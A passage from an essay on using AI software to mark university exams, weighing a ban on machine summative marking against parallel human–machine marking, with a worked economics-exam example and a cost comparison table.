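Maclure replied in 2021 that this compares the software with an isolated human mind. Courts, for example, have procedures meant to limit the effects of any one judge's biases, and exam boards use training, monitoring and appeals for a similar purpose. Adams adds that shared social norms make human decisions easier to understand, even when the person who made them can't explain them well.

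Maclure is right that the fair comparison is between whole marking systems, but this doesn't settle the matter in favour of people, because an exam board could also check software with seeds, audits and appeals. A colleague can correct a single bad mark without knowing what caused it, whether an examiner or software gave it. To find the other students affected, the board needs to know the cause, and with current models it often can't be sure. This is a good reason to ask for more evidence about software that marks thousands of scripts than about one examiner who marks 200.

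### Keeping machines out of summative marking

Some researchers would keep AI marks out of high-stakes assessment altogether. Williamson quotes Tate and colleagues, who in 2024 advised against using AI for high-stakes summative purposes or to replace teachers' evaluation. Their evidence came from older models, but other objections would still apply to better software. Teachers who stop marking exams may lose expertise they now use in their classrooms, and fewer people could take over if the software failed in the middle of the marking season. Students might learn to write in whatever style the software rewarded. A system trained on last year's marks could also keep applying old standards after teachers' ideas of good work in a subject had changed.

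Most of these harms come from replacing human markers. In parallel marking, a person still reads every script, and comparing their marks with the machine's might catch human errors. A complete ban on machine marks would rule out this use too. Williamson says Ofqual is particularly supportive of exploring AI for quality assurance. Defenders of a complete ban could answer that a board that has paid for a machine second marker will eventually question why it still needs the human one. That is a fair reason to keep the ban on AI as the sole marker, but it doesn't justify banning parallel marking.

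### One exam run two ways

Suppose the university uses quick reviews for the 600-script economics exam. As in the earlier example, a marker raises a student's mark from 64 to 68, and the student just misses a First.

With parallel marking, the same marker reads the essay for 12 minutes without seeing the 64 and gives it 71. The two marks fall in different degree classes, so the essay goes to another marker, who hasn't seen either mark and gives it 70. Under the university's rules that mark is final, so the student gets a First. These marks are invented, and parallel marking wouldn't always help her. If the first marker had given 66, both marks would have been in the same class and the essay wouldn't have gone to another marker.

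| | Review of every mark | Parallel marking |
|---|---|---|
| Human hours | 30 | About 164 to 198 |
| Cost at £15 an hour | £450 | About £2,500 to £3,000 |
| Anchoring | Every marker sees the proposed mark first | None on the machine mark, if the system hides it from both markers |
| Record for an appeal | The proposed mark, the final mark and perhaps the review time | An independent human mark, the machine mark and any further mark |
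| What remains unproven | How many errors markers catch or add in three minutes | Whether a machine second mark makes results more accurate than one human marker does |

Marking every script once without software would cost £1,800. Compared with that, a university spends more on checking if it uses parallel marking and less on marking if it uses quick review. A university that presents the two as versions of the same safeguard hides a large difference in how much human work each student gets.

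If the student appealed after the quick review, the university could tell her that a person had raised her mark, but not what that person would have given without seeing the 64. Parallel marking would let the university show her an expert's mark that the software had not influenced.

Even so, spending the extra £2,000 or more might bring little benefit. The research on double marking studied pairs of human markers, whose errors differ from those of a person paired with a language model. The university could first try a cheaper test by hiding the proposed mark on 60 random scripts and giving markers the full 12 minutes for each. This would add nine hours to the quick review. If the marks on those scripts were much more spread out than the marks on the other 540, the proposed marks were probably leading reviewers to mark closer to the middle, though 60 scripts would be too few to detect a small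 effect.
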